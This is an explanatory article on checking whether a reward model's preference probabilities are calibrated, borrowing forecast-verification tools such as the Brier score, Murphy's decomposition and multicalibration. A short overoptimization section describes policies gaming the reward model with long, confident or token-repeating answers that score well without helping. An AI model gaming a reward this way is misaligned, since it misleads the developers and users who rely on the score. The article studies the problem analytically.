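# What it means for a reward model to be well calibrated, and how to verify it

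## Reward models, and what forecasters ask of a probability

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number that estimates how good people would find the answer. Developers train reward models on human comparisons between answers, then use the scores to improve a language model, mostly for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness or the style of a summary. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

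The difference between a reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt also gives a probability that people would prefer the first. Meteorologists, who issue probabilities every day, have worked for well over a century on how to check them against what happens. Their methods can be used, with little change, to check a reward model's probabilities against people's choices. It is less clear whether a reward model that passes these tests is any safer to optimize against.

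### From human choices to a preference probability

The training data consist of comparisons. A developer collects prompts, takes two answers to each, usually from a language model, and has people mark the one they prefer without scoring either. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, the score. Training adjusts the network until the scores fit people's choices.

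The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how people choose. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and it supposes that a judge picks one item over another with a probability equal to that item's share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, as in Lambert's derivation, the share depends on the score difference alone:

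P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. The sigmoid, or logistic function, turns any difference between them into a number between 0 and 1, which is the preference probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 1.8 and answer B a score of 0.7. The difference is 1.1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is sigmoid(1.1), or about 0.75. Adding 10, or any other constant, to both scores doesn't change the difference or the probability. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because the formula only compares answers to the same prompt. A single score therefore means nothing by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this as the reason a reward model's output is not a calibrated probability. This is true of single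 scores, but it doesn't show how well calibrated the probabilities for pairs are.

Scaling the scores, however, does change the probability. If they are doubled to 3.6 and 1.4, A still ranks first, but the difference rises to 2.2 and the probability to 0.90. Two reward models can therefore agree on every ranking, and so pick the preferred answer equally often, while one is far more confident than the other.

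Training minimizes the log-loss, which for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the person chose. At a probability of 0.75 for A, the loss is 0.29 if the person picks A and 1.39 if the person picks B. At a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69 either way. If people choose A 75 percent of the time, a probability of 0.75 gives the lowest average loss, so minimizing the loss pushes the model toward accurate probabilities. This is a reason to expect a reward model trained on plenty of data to be decently calibrated on pairs like those in its training set. Good calibration is not guaranteed, because a large network can fit a finite set of comparisons too closely. Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass over the data for this reason.

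The formula may also misdescribe people's preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind it and says they often fail in practice: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between scores matters, and comparisons are independent of each other and of who is judging. The assumption about differences means that, in the Bradley–Terry model, two preference rates can determine a third. If 75 percent of people prefer A to B and 75 percent prefer B to C, the odds are 3 to 1 each time, and the model multiplies them to get 9 to 1, or 90 percent, for A over C. If the real figure is 80 percent, no set of scores can reproduce all three percentages, and collecting more comparisons won't change that.

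### Two ways of optimizing against the scores

The language model being optimized is the policy, and the model it started from is the reference policy. Developers commonly use a reward model in two ways to get better answers than the reference policy gives, and both rely heavily on the highest scores.

Best-of-N, the simpler method, draws N answers from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. Let u be an answer's score quantile, the share of the reference policy's answers to that prompt that score lower. An answer at quantile u has the highest score only if the other N − 1 draws all score below it, which has probability u^(N−1), and it could have been any of the N draws. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the answer's weight by N·u^(N−1), a formula that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives and that holds as long as answers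 do not tie. With N = 16, the median answer's weight falls to about one two-thousandth of its original value, while the weight of an answer at the very top is multiplied by 16. Half of the answers that best-of-16 returns come from the top 4 percent or so. The formula depends only on how the answers rank, so the doubling of scores that moved the preference probability from 0.75 to 0.90 has no effect on best-of-N.

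Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, making high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, the policy would drift toward whatever scores highest, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under the new policy than under the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the new policy often produces answers that the reference policy would almost never produce.

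With a coefficient β on the penalty, the aim is to maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence. This problem has an exact solution:

ideal policy(answer) = reference policy(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β) / Z

The number Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Lambert's derivation combines the score and the penalty into a single average and rewrites it, apart from a constant, as the KL divergence between the policy and the expression on the right. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the expression is the optimum. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) prove in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* that it is the only one.

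For the answers with scores 1.8 and 0.7, a β of 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by e^1.1, or about 3. A β of 0.1 multiplies them by e^11, or about 60,000. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt again changes nothing, because Z absorbs it. Unlike in best-of-N, the scale of the scores matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If the reward model is overconfident, the penalty is in effect weaker than the chosen β suggests.

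Actual training only approximates this ideal. In a small experiment, Choi and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Quality improved about half as much as it would have under the ideal solution at the same KL divergence.

Best-of-N also has a KL divergence, although it trains nothing. Averaging the logarithm of its weights gives log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16. Like much of the literature, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to put best-of-N and reinforcement learning on a common axis. But *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites proofs that the formula is only an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a case in which the gap between the bound and the exact value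 grows without limit. If a policy has only two equally likely answers, for instance, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, for any N. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a comparable amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

### Overoptimization

The developer wants to improve the true reward, the quality that the score is supposed to track, but the optimizer raises the score itself, the proxy reward. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and in their experiments the true reward first rises and then falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling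 laws for reward optimization*, describe the same pattern in terms of a KL budget, beyond which performance can level off or get worse.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores are an imperfect measure of quality. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being helpful, and repeated rare tokens (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write) that raise the score because of an accident in the reward model's training.

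If the preference probabilities are accurate, a higher score should mean that people prefer the answer. But the log-loss favours accurate probabilities on the pairs that people compared, and most of those are pairs of fairly ordinary answers. Best-of-N with a large N, or reinforcement learning with a small β, returns answers that may be rare in such data or absent from it. So the value of a calibration check depends a good deal on which answers it includes.

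### What forecasters ask of a probability

A forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain is hard to fault on any one day, because it favors rain but allows for dry weather. Only a long record of forecasts and outcomes can show whether the forecaster's probabilities are trustworthy. Meteorologists call the study of such records forecast verification. The subject had been controversial for more than half a century when Brier (1950) took it up at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, and one of the main difficulties was agreeing on a "scale of goodness".

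Brier proposed squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and averaging the squares over many days. In the form now usual, a 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. Someone who says 50 percent every day scores 0.25 regardless of the weather. Like the log-loss, the Brier score gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe.

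A single number may not show why a forecaster does well or badly, and later work separated two qualities, the first of which is calibration. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) calls a method calibrated if events to which it gives probability p occur with relative frequency p. For example, it should rain on 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast of rain.

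Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells residents only how often it rains on average. A colleague who announces 80 percent on two days in seven and 10 percent on the other five, and whose forecasts match how often it rains, is equally well calibrated and much more helpful. The colleague's forecasts have greater sharpness, which for a yes-or-no event is how far the probabilities lie from one half. Sharpness is of little use without calibration, since anyone can announce 0 or 100 percent and often be wrong.

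Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, turned this into the rule that forecasters should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. They point out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. They supported the rule partly with a simulation in which four forecasters predicted a quantity such as temperature over 10,000 rounds. One knew the true distribution each time, one knew only the long-run distribution, and the other two made errors that varied from round to round. All four looked essentially perfect on the calibration check that was standard at the time.

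The 2007 paper conjectured a link between sharpness and ideal forecasts. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) proves a related result, that minimizing the average loss is equivalent to maximizing sharpness among forecasts that are calibrated in the sense of the rain example. Weather services still follow the rule. *Radar Maxima* (2025), for instance, applies it to forecasts of heavy rain, using records from 399 stations.

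A reward model gives a probability that people prefer the first of two answers, much as a forecaster gives a probability that it will rain on a given day. The exact counterpart of the almanac forecaster is a reward model that gives every pair of answers a probability of 0.5. If the order of the two answers is random, people prefer the first one half the time, so this model is perfectly calibrated even though it has learned nothing. The analogy with weather forecasting is weaker in two ways. Two people who see the same pair of answers may choose differently, whereas a rain gauge settles whether it rained. A policy under optimization also changes its answers in response to the scores, but the weather does not respond to the forecast.

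Papers on reward models also use the word calibration for several other things. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an answer's calibrated reward as the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that it outscores, which is the quantile u again. This depends only on ranks, so it doesn't show whether a preference probability of 75 percent comes true 75 percent of the time. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that reward models overrate the answers of certain language models. It adds an offset to the scores of such a language model's answers until their average predicted win rate matches the rate implied by the language model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models' answers. It then trains the reward model further on the corrected comparisons. This is closer to what forecasters mean, but the average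 can match even when the probabilities for individual pairs are badly off. Other researchers use the word for removing a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, from the scores after training. In work on chatbots, it often concerns the confidence a chatbot states in words, which is usually tested against whether the answer is correct, not whether people prefer it. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses the forecasters' meaning, in which predicted preference probabilities are well calibrated if they match the true ones. Researchers have to estimate the true probabilities from people's choices.

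## Defining calibration, resolution and sharpness for preference probabilities

The formal definitions use a record of comparisons. Each entry contains two answers to one prompt in random order, the reward model's preference probability p for the first answer, and an outcome y, which is 1 if a person preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. Entries with the same p form a group. For each group, w is its share of all entries and o is the rate at which people prefer the first answer. ȳ is that rate over the whole record. The definitions treat these rates as known, although in practice they have to be estimated from a limited number of comparisons.

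A reward model is calibrated if o equals p in every group. Four sums over the groups measure how far it departs from this and how informative its probabilities are:

ECE = Σ w · |p − o|

reliability = Σ w · (p − o)²

resolution = Σ w · (o − ȳ)²

sharpness = Σ w · (p − ½)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) and reliability both measure departures from calibration, so zero is the best value for either, although the name "reliability" suggests that higher is better. Resolution is high if people's choices differ a lot from group to group.

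A group of pairs can have a rate of 0.7 because seven people in ten prefer the first answer in every pair, or because everyone agrees on each pair and the first answer wins in seven pairs out of ten. A reward model that gives 0.7 for every pair is calibrated in both cases, but in the second case a better model would give 1 or 0 for each pair.

The names vary from paper to paper. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) gives "miscalibration" as another name for reliability and "discrimination" as another name for resolution. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide by a working group of meteorologists, lists discrimination as a separate property, meaning whether forecasters give an event higher probabilities on the occasions when it occurs. "Sharpness" is the most misleading of these words. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the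 Yates covariance decomposition*, uses it for the average of o(1 − o), the variation in outcomes that remains within groups, which goes down as forecasts get better.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score combines reliability and resolution with a third term that depends only on the outcomes. To derive this, take a single group. In a share o of its entries people chose the first answer, and each of these costs (1 − p)². Each of the others costs p². The average cost in the group is therefore

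o(1 − p)² + (1 − o)p² = (p − o)² + o(1 − o)

Both sides expand to o − 2op + p². The term (p − o)² is the model's calibration error in this group, and o(1 − o) is the variance of the outcomes. The model can't reduce this variance term as long as it gives all these pairs the same probability.

Averaging (p − o)² over the groups gives reliability. For the other term, the average of o over the groups is ȳ, and the average of o² is ȳ² plus the variance of o, which is the resolution. The average of o(1 − o) is therefore ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the resolution, and so

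Brier score = reliability − resolution + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Meteorologists call ȳ(1 − ȳ) the uncertainty.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gets the same result by comparing three sets of forecasts: the original ones, a recalibrated version that replaces each group's p with its o, and a constant forecast of ȳ. Reliability is how much recalibration lowers the Brier score. Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant one, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's own score. This argument works for other scores too, so the log-loss used in training splits into the same three parts.

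In weather forecasting, the uncertainty term depends on the climate. It is 0.21 in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days and 0.09 where it rains on 10 percent, so a forecaster in the drier town gets a better Brier score for the same skill. For preference probabilities, the term is 0.25 whatever people's tastes, provided the two answers in each pair are listed in random order. Swapping the answers changes p to 1 − p and y to 1 − y, so the squared error stays the same. If every pair is listed in both orders, people prefer the first answer in exactly half of the entries, which makes the term ½ × ½ = 0.25. A random order has the same effect on average. This order should be independent of the order in which people saw the answers, because some people lean toward whichever answer they read first.

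These measures can be misleading if the order within each pair isn't randomized. In the test data of *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the preferred item always comes second, so the label never varies and the reliability diagrams cover only half of the range of probabilities. With such data, the formulas above would give o = 1 in every group (or 0, depending on which item the probabilities refer to). Uncertainty and resolution would both be zero for any model, and a perfectly calibrated model would seem to be off by 0.3 wherever it gave the preferred answer 0.7. Randomizing the order within each pair before the check solves the problem.

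All test sets share the fixed baseline of 0.25, but they can still differ in difficulty. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, even a model that predicted the true rates would have a resolution of only 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.21. If everyone agreed on every pair, a perfect model would have a resolution of 0.25 and a Brier score of zero. A mediocre Brier score may therefore reflect disagreement among people more than a fault in the reward model.

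The decomposition also shows the flaw in a reward model that gives every pair 0.5, the counterpart of the almanac forecaster. All its pairs fall into one group, in which p and o are both one half, so its reliability, resolution and sharpness are all zero and its Brier score is 0.25. Calibration only constrains the groups that a model's own probabilities create, so it doesn't require the model to distinguish between pairs. This model must give all the answers to a prompt the same score, so best-of-N would choose at random, and the ideal policy under a KL penalty would be the reference policy.

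According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast has a Brier score below its uncertainty term, which means its resolution is greater than its reliability term. For preference probabilities, this means a score below 0.25. A reward model can score above 0.25 even if it usually picks the right answer. If it gives the answer it prefers a probability of 0.95 on every pair but is right only 60 percent of the time, its reliability is 0.1225, its resolution is 0.01, and its Brier score is 0.3625, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving 0.5 every time.

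Resolution also needs a second measure beside it, because it does not depend on whether predictions point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a classifier that is certain and always wrong has the highest possible resolution, equal to the uncertainty, and a reliability term of 1. If a software bug reversed a reward model's scores, its resolution would not change, and only the reliability term would reveal the fault.

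### A miscalibrated model that forecasts better

Two reward models, A and B, are each right on 68 percent of pairs. On 40 percent of pairs, Model A assigns its favoured answer a probability of 0.9 and is right 80 percent of the time. On the remaining pairs, it assigns its favoured answer a probability of 0.6 and is right 60 percent of the time. Model B assigns its favoured answer a probability of 0.68 on every pair.

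Because the order is random, Model A's favourite comes first in half of its confident pairs, where p is 0.9 and o is 0.8, and second in the other half, where p is 0.1 and o is 0.2. Both halves have the same gap between p and o and the same distances from one half, so one calculation covers both. For Model A:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.04

reliability = 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0² = 0.004

resolution = 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.036 + 0.006 = 0.042

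Brier score = 0.004 − 0.042 + 0.25 = 0.212

Model B has no calibration error. Its resolution is 0.18², or 0.0324, and its Brier score is 0.25 − 0.0324 = 0.2176. The table also shows the constant model and a recalibrated Model A, which gives 0.8 instead of 0.9 on the confident pairs.

| | Always 0.5 | Model B | Model A | Model A, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
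| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0324 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Sharpness | 0 | 0.0324 | 0.07 | 0.042 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.2176 | 0.212 | 0.208 |

Model A is the better forecaster, even though Model B has a lower ECE and the two are equally accurate. A separates pairs on which its favoured response wins 80 percent of the time from pairs on which it wins only 60 percent, and this lowers its Brier score by more than its overconfidence raises it. A developer who wanted to send the doubtful pairs to human judges could use A to find them, but not B. A's overconfidence is also easy to correct, while no adjustment of B's probabilities would separate the two groups.

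Replacing Model A's confidence in the answers it favours with their average success rate gives Model B's probabilities. Merging groups and assigning each merged group its average success rate never harms calibration, but it usually lowers resolution. Merging all pairs, regardless of which answer the model favours, gives a constant probability of 0.5.

If Model A gave 0.96 instead of 0.9 on its confident pairs and was still right on 80 percent of them, its reliability term would rise to about 0.0102 and its Brier score to 0.2182, slightly worse than Model B's. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. By that measure, Model A wins narrowly at 0.9, with 0.622 against Model B's 0.627, and loses its lead just above 0.91. So when one of two models is overconfident, which one ranks higher can depend on the scoring rule.

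Resolution also depends on which outcome is recorded. Some checks record whether people preferred the answer the model scored higher, rather than whether they preferred the first answer. The overall rate is then the accuracy, 0.68, instead of one half, so the uncertainty term is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176. Model A's resolution drops to 0.0096 and Model B's to zero, while the reliability terms and Brier scores stay the same. Resolution no longer reflects how often the model scores the preferred answer higher, only whether it is more confident on the pairs where people agree with it more often. Resolution figures from two evaluations are comparable only if both record the same outcome.

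The constant forecast may also be too easy a benchmark. Siegert recommends comparing a forecast with the best readily available fallback, which for weather might be a projection from last year's temperature. For reward models, the fallback could be a rule based on length. If people preferred the longer answer 60 percent of the time, a rule that always gave it 0.6 would have a Brier score of 0.24. Measured against this rule, Model A's resolution would be 0.032 and Model B's 0.0224, so counting words would be enough to achieve about a quarter of Model A's apparent skill and nearly a third of Model B's.

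### Sharpness and overconfidence

In the table, sharpness equals resolution for every calibrated model because the two sums are the same when p equals o in every group. Model A has a sharpness of 0.07 but a resolution of 0.042 because it is overconfident, meaning that its probabilities lie farther from one half than people's preference rates do. An underconfident model has more resolution than sharpness.

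The Brier score has another decomposition, due to the psychologist J. Frank Yates, that shows when sharpness pays. Hebling Vieira derives it from the variances of the forecasts and the outcomes and the covariance between them. With a random order the average forecast and the average outcome are both one half, which removes one of its terms and leaves

Brier score = sharpness − 2 × covariance + 0.25

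Increasing sharpness alone makes the Brier score worse. The score improves only if the covariance rises by more than half as much as the sharpness. Model A's covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.054, which gives 0.07 − 0.108 + 0.25 = 0.212 again. For a calibrated model, the covariance equals the sharpness, so each unit of sharpness lowers the Brier score by one unit. This is why forecasters maximize sharpness subject to calibration. For an uncalibrated model, resolution is the more useful measure.

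Equal sharpness and resolution do not prove calibration, since errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the response it favours on half of the pairs, where it is right 70 percent of the time, and 0.7 on the other half, where it is right 90 percent of the time. Its sharpness and resolution are both 0.1, but every probability is off by 0.2.

### Calibration within groups of prompts

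Errors can also cancel among pairs that receive the same probability. Suppose a reward model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the higher-scoring response in every pair, and half of the prompts ask for code and half for fiction. The higher-scoring response wins 85 percent of the code comparisons and 55 percent of the fiction comparisons. It therefore wins 70 percent overall, so the model is perfectly calibrated on the whole test set, with an ECE of zero. But the model is underconfident by 0.15 on code and overconfident by 0.15 on fiction, so a developer who used it only for fiction would rely on probabilities that are too high.

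A stronger definition, called multicalibration, rules this out by requiring calibration within each of many groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a fairness standard for algorithms that make predictions about people, such as who will repay a loan. The paper points out that a lender could predict a community's average repayment rate for every member. The predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the community, but its most creditworthy members would be treated as riskier than they are.

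Their definition starts with a collection of groups, which may overlap. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if, for every group and every value v, the average true probability among the group's members who are given the prediction v is within a small tolerance α of v. The definition makes a small allowance for sets too small to judge. With a single group that contains everyone, this is ordinary calibration up to the tolerance.

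The strength of the requirement depends on the collection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that protecting every conceivable group would take essentially perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. They therefore restrict the collection to fairly large groups that a given class of simple computations can identify, such as combinations of four attributes. They also prove that a correction applied after training can make any predictor multicalibrated without increasing its squared distance from the true probabilities, so multicalibration, unlike some other fairness criteria, does not require sacrificing accuracy.

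For a reward model, natural groups include subject areas, languages and kinds of request. Known biases also define groups. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and treats each bias as miscalibration within a group. For example, a judge that favours answers from its own model family is overconfident on pairs where only one answer comes from that family. The paper calculates the average gap between outcome and confidence in each confidence band and uses the largest as the measure of a group's bias, because errors of opposite sign could cancel in an average over all bands.

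Groups based on a difference between the two answers, such as length, need to record the direction of the difference. Suppose a reward model gives 0.7 to a set of pairs, and the first answer is longer in half of them and shorter in the other half. If people prefer the first answer 60 percent of the time when it is longer and 80 percent of the time when it is shorter, the overall rate is 70 percent. A group defined as "pairs with a large difference in length" would mix the two cases and show no error, but the group "pairs in which the first answer is longer" would show that the model overrates length. The CaLLM paper puts the answers in a fixed order before it assigns groups, using a rule that depends on neither the outcome nor the judge's confidence, such as the alphabetical order of the models that wrote them. A random order also works if the group records which answer is longer. Within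 such a group, people may not prefer the first answer half the time, so the uncertainty term can be below 0.25.

Multicalibration also exposes a model that gives 0.5 to every pair. The CaLLM paper proves that a constant 0.5 can be perfectly calibrated overall and still biased within a group. In the extreme case where people always prefer the longer answer, this prediction would be off by 0.5 on every pair whose first answer is longer. To be calibrated in a group where the preference rate is not 0.5, a model has to give probabilities other than 0.5, so it has to learn something about what people prefer.

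If every pair were its own group, the model's probability for each pair would have to match the share of people who prefer the first answer. Testing this requires several judgments per pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims at this standard with an ensemble, a set of reward models that each vote for one answer. The share of models that vote for an answer should match the share of annotators who do. The paper's ensembles had eight models each, but two to four were enough to match the annotators' votes better than any single model could, with little gain beyond about six. However, a single model in this comparison casts an all-or-nothing vote, so the result doesn't show that an ensemble beats a single reward model that gives well-calibrated probabilities.

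### From pairs to rankings

All the definitions so far concern two answers, but best-of-N compares many. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, ICML 2026) extends calibration to models that give a probability to every ordering of m items. A reward model becomes such a model under the Plackett–Luce assumption that a person picks each item as the best with probability proportional to its strength, then chooses among the remaining items in the same way until none are left. With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

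Thies and colleagues define calibration at several levels of detail:

| Definition | What has to match people's choices |
|---|---|
| Full-rank calibration | The whole set of probabilities for all orderings of the m items |
| Sub-k calibration | The probabilities for the orderings of any k of the items; sub-2 concerns pairs |
| Top-k calibration | The probabilities for which items take the first k places, and in what order; top-1 concerns the best item |
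| Rankwise calibration | The probability of each ordering, considered separately |

Full-rank and rankwise calibration differ in which cases they group together. In their weather example, one forecast gives sun, rain and snow probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the two forecasts are equally common, and it rains 20 percent of the time after the first and 40 percent after the second, the 0.3 for rain is right on average, although neither forecast is fully right. Rankwise calibration similarly pools cases that give a ranking the same probability, even if their other probabilities differ. For pairs, the two definitions are equivalent because one probability determines the other.

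Full-rank calibration implies all the other kinds. For example, the probability that A ranks above B is the sum of the probabilities of all the orderings that place A above B, so if every ordering has the right probability, the sum is right as well. The converse fails for every kind except top-(m − 1) calibration, because errors in individual orderings can cancel in a sum. Top-(m − 1) calibration is equivalent to full-rank calibration because the first m − 1 places determine which item comes last. Calibration on pairs does not imply calibration for the top choice, or vice versa.

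Their counterexample has three answers, A, B and C, and people who produce all six orderings equally often. The model gives a probability of 1/3 to the ordering A, B, C and to its reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. The chance that A beats B is then 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12, or one half, which is correct, and the same is true of the other two pairs. But the model's probability for every ordering is wrong, since each should be 1/6. It also gives B a 1/6 chance of coming first, when the true figure is 1/3.

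A reward model with one score per answer can't make this mistake, because even odds on every pair require three equal scores, which make all six orderings equally likely under Plackett–Luce. It can make the reverse mistake. Suppose people's orderings follow the uneven distribution, because one camp likes A best and C least, an equally large camp has the opposite taste, and B is the compromise. Each pair splits evenly, so a reward model trained on pairs gives all three answers the same score. It is perfectly calibrated on pairs, but it predicts that each answer is the best for a third of people, when B is the best for only a sixth. Thies and colleagues note that their result on pairs and full rankings also covers Plackett–Luce models.

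A model can also be top-1 calibrated but get the pairwise probabilities wrong. In another of their examples, the model gives probability 1/3 to each of the orderings A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B, while people again produce all six orderings equally often. The model is top-1 calibrated because both it and people put each answer first a third of the time. But it gives A a 2/3 chance of beating B when the true probability is 1/2, and it is off by the same amount on the other two pairs.

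The gap between calibration on pairs and on rankings also appears in real data. Thies and colleagues tested several ranking methods on two datasets of people's rankings, one of political parties and one of movies. A method that predicted each pair separately had the best calibration on pairs. When they fitted Plackett–Luce strengths to its predictions to get probabilities for longer rankings, the result was poorly calibrated. The study used small networks and decision trees on datasets of 170 and 602 people, so the effect may differ in size for reward models.

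Sub-2 calibration is the right definition for pairwise comparison. It is equivalent to o = p, and it fits the data developers already collect. It suits any use in which the reward model predicts a choice between two answers, such as estimating how often people would prefer a new policy's answers to an old one's. If the prompts come from several domains, it should hold within each one.

For choosing the best of several answers, the closest match is top-1 calibration, with as many candidates as the reward model will have to choose from. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that answer i is the best of N is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths, or in terms of scores:

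P(i is best) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(1)) + … + exp(r(N)))

An answer with a score of 1.8 has a 0.75 probability of being preferred to a single rival with a score of 0.7. Its probability of being the best is 0.50 against three such rivals and 0.17 against fifteen. These figures assume that each additional rival takes its own share of the choices. If the three rivals are nearly identical, as answers from the same policy often are, a person who prefers the high-scoring answer to one of them will usually prefer it to all three. The high-scoring answer's true chance of being the best is then close to 0.75, so the reward model's 0.50 is too low, even if the model is perfectly calibrated on pairs.

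Testing this takes different data, in which people pick the best of a whole set of answers. Thies and colleagues suggest starting with pairs and moving on to larger sets only if the ECE is acceptable. They consider an ECE above about 0.1 on pairs enough to rule out calibration on longer rankings. That order makes sense for full rankings, which can't be right if the pairs are wrong. It is less suited to best-of-N, since a model can fail on pairs and still be right about the top choice, so a developer who cares about best-of-N should test the top choice directly. Top-1 calibration only concerns how often the chosen answer is the best of its set. It doesn't measure how good that answer is, or how much worse than the best it is when the reward model chooses wrongly.

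## Choosing whose preferences the reward model is checked against

In the definitions so far, the outcome y is one person's choice. Many published checks use a different kind of label, and the same reward model can look well calibrated against one kind and badly calibrated against another. Whoever runs a check therefore has to decide first what the probability is meant to predict.

### Kinds of outcome label

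A single vote per pair fits the preference probability most directly. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) define the target for language models that act as judges as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a given answer, so each vote is one sample from that distribution. Collecting only one vote per pair also leaves more labels for other pairs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible.

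One vote shows little about how annotators split on a pair. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes a pair of summaries from the same dataset that split 22 annotators evenly and another on which all 22 agreed. A single vote would label either pair 1 or 0. But a calibration check averages over many pairs with similar predicted probabilities, so it doesn't require the split on each. A fixed number of votes is better spread over different pairs, because the pairs in a group also differ from one another and a larger sample of pairs averages out those differences.

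Vote shares from several annotators let us test the reward model on individual pairs and measure disagreement. They cost more to collect, and they are coarse, since four votes can only give 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Some public data of this kind exist, but not much. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four such datasets, which range from about 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons after preprocessing.

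When a question has a right answer, a program or an answer key can supply the label. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark with one part based on human preferences and another on verifiable correctness. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the correctness part has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, drawn from tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Checking against an answer key catches fluent mistakes that can fool people. If 60 percent of people prefer a fluent wrong answer to a terse right one, a reward model that gives the fluent answer a 0.6 probability of being preferred predicts people's preferences accurately but favors the incorrect answer.

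Curated benchmarks assign right answers to questions that have no answer key. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them with one right answer and three wrong ones. For factual questions, two language models judged each answer independently, and the team kept a label only if they agreed. For instructions such as answering without the letter u, a program checked compliance. The team avoided preference labels because they are subjective, and it kept the safety prompts conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. These choices make the benchmark a clean test of accuracy, but they exclude many of the pairs for which a probability near one half would be correct.

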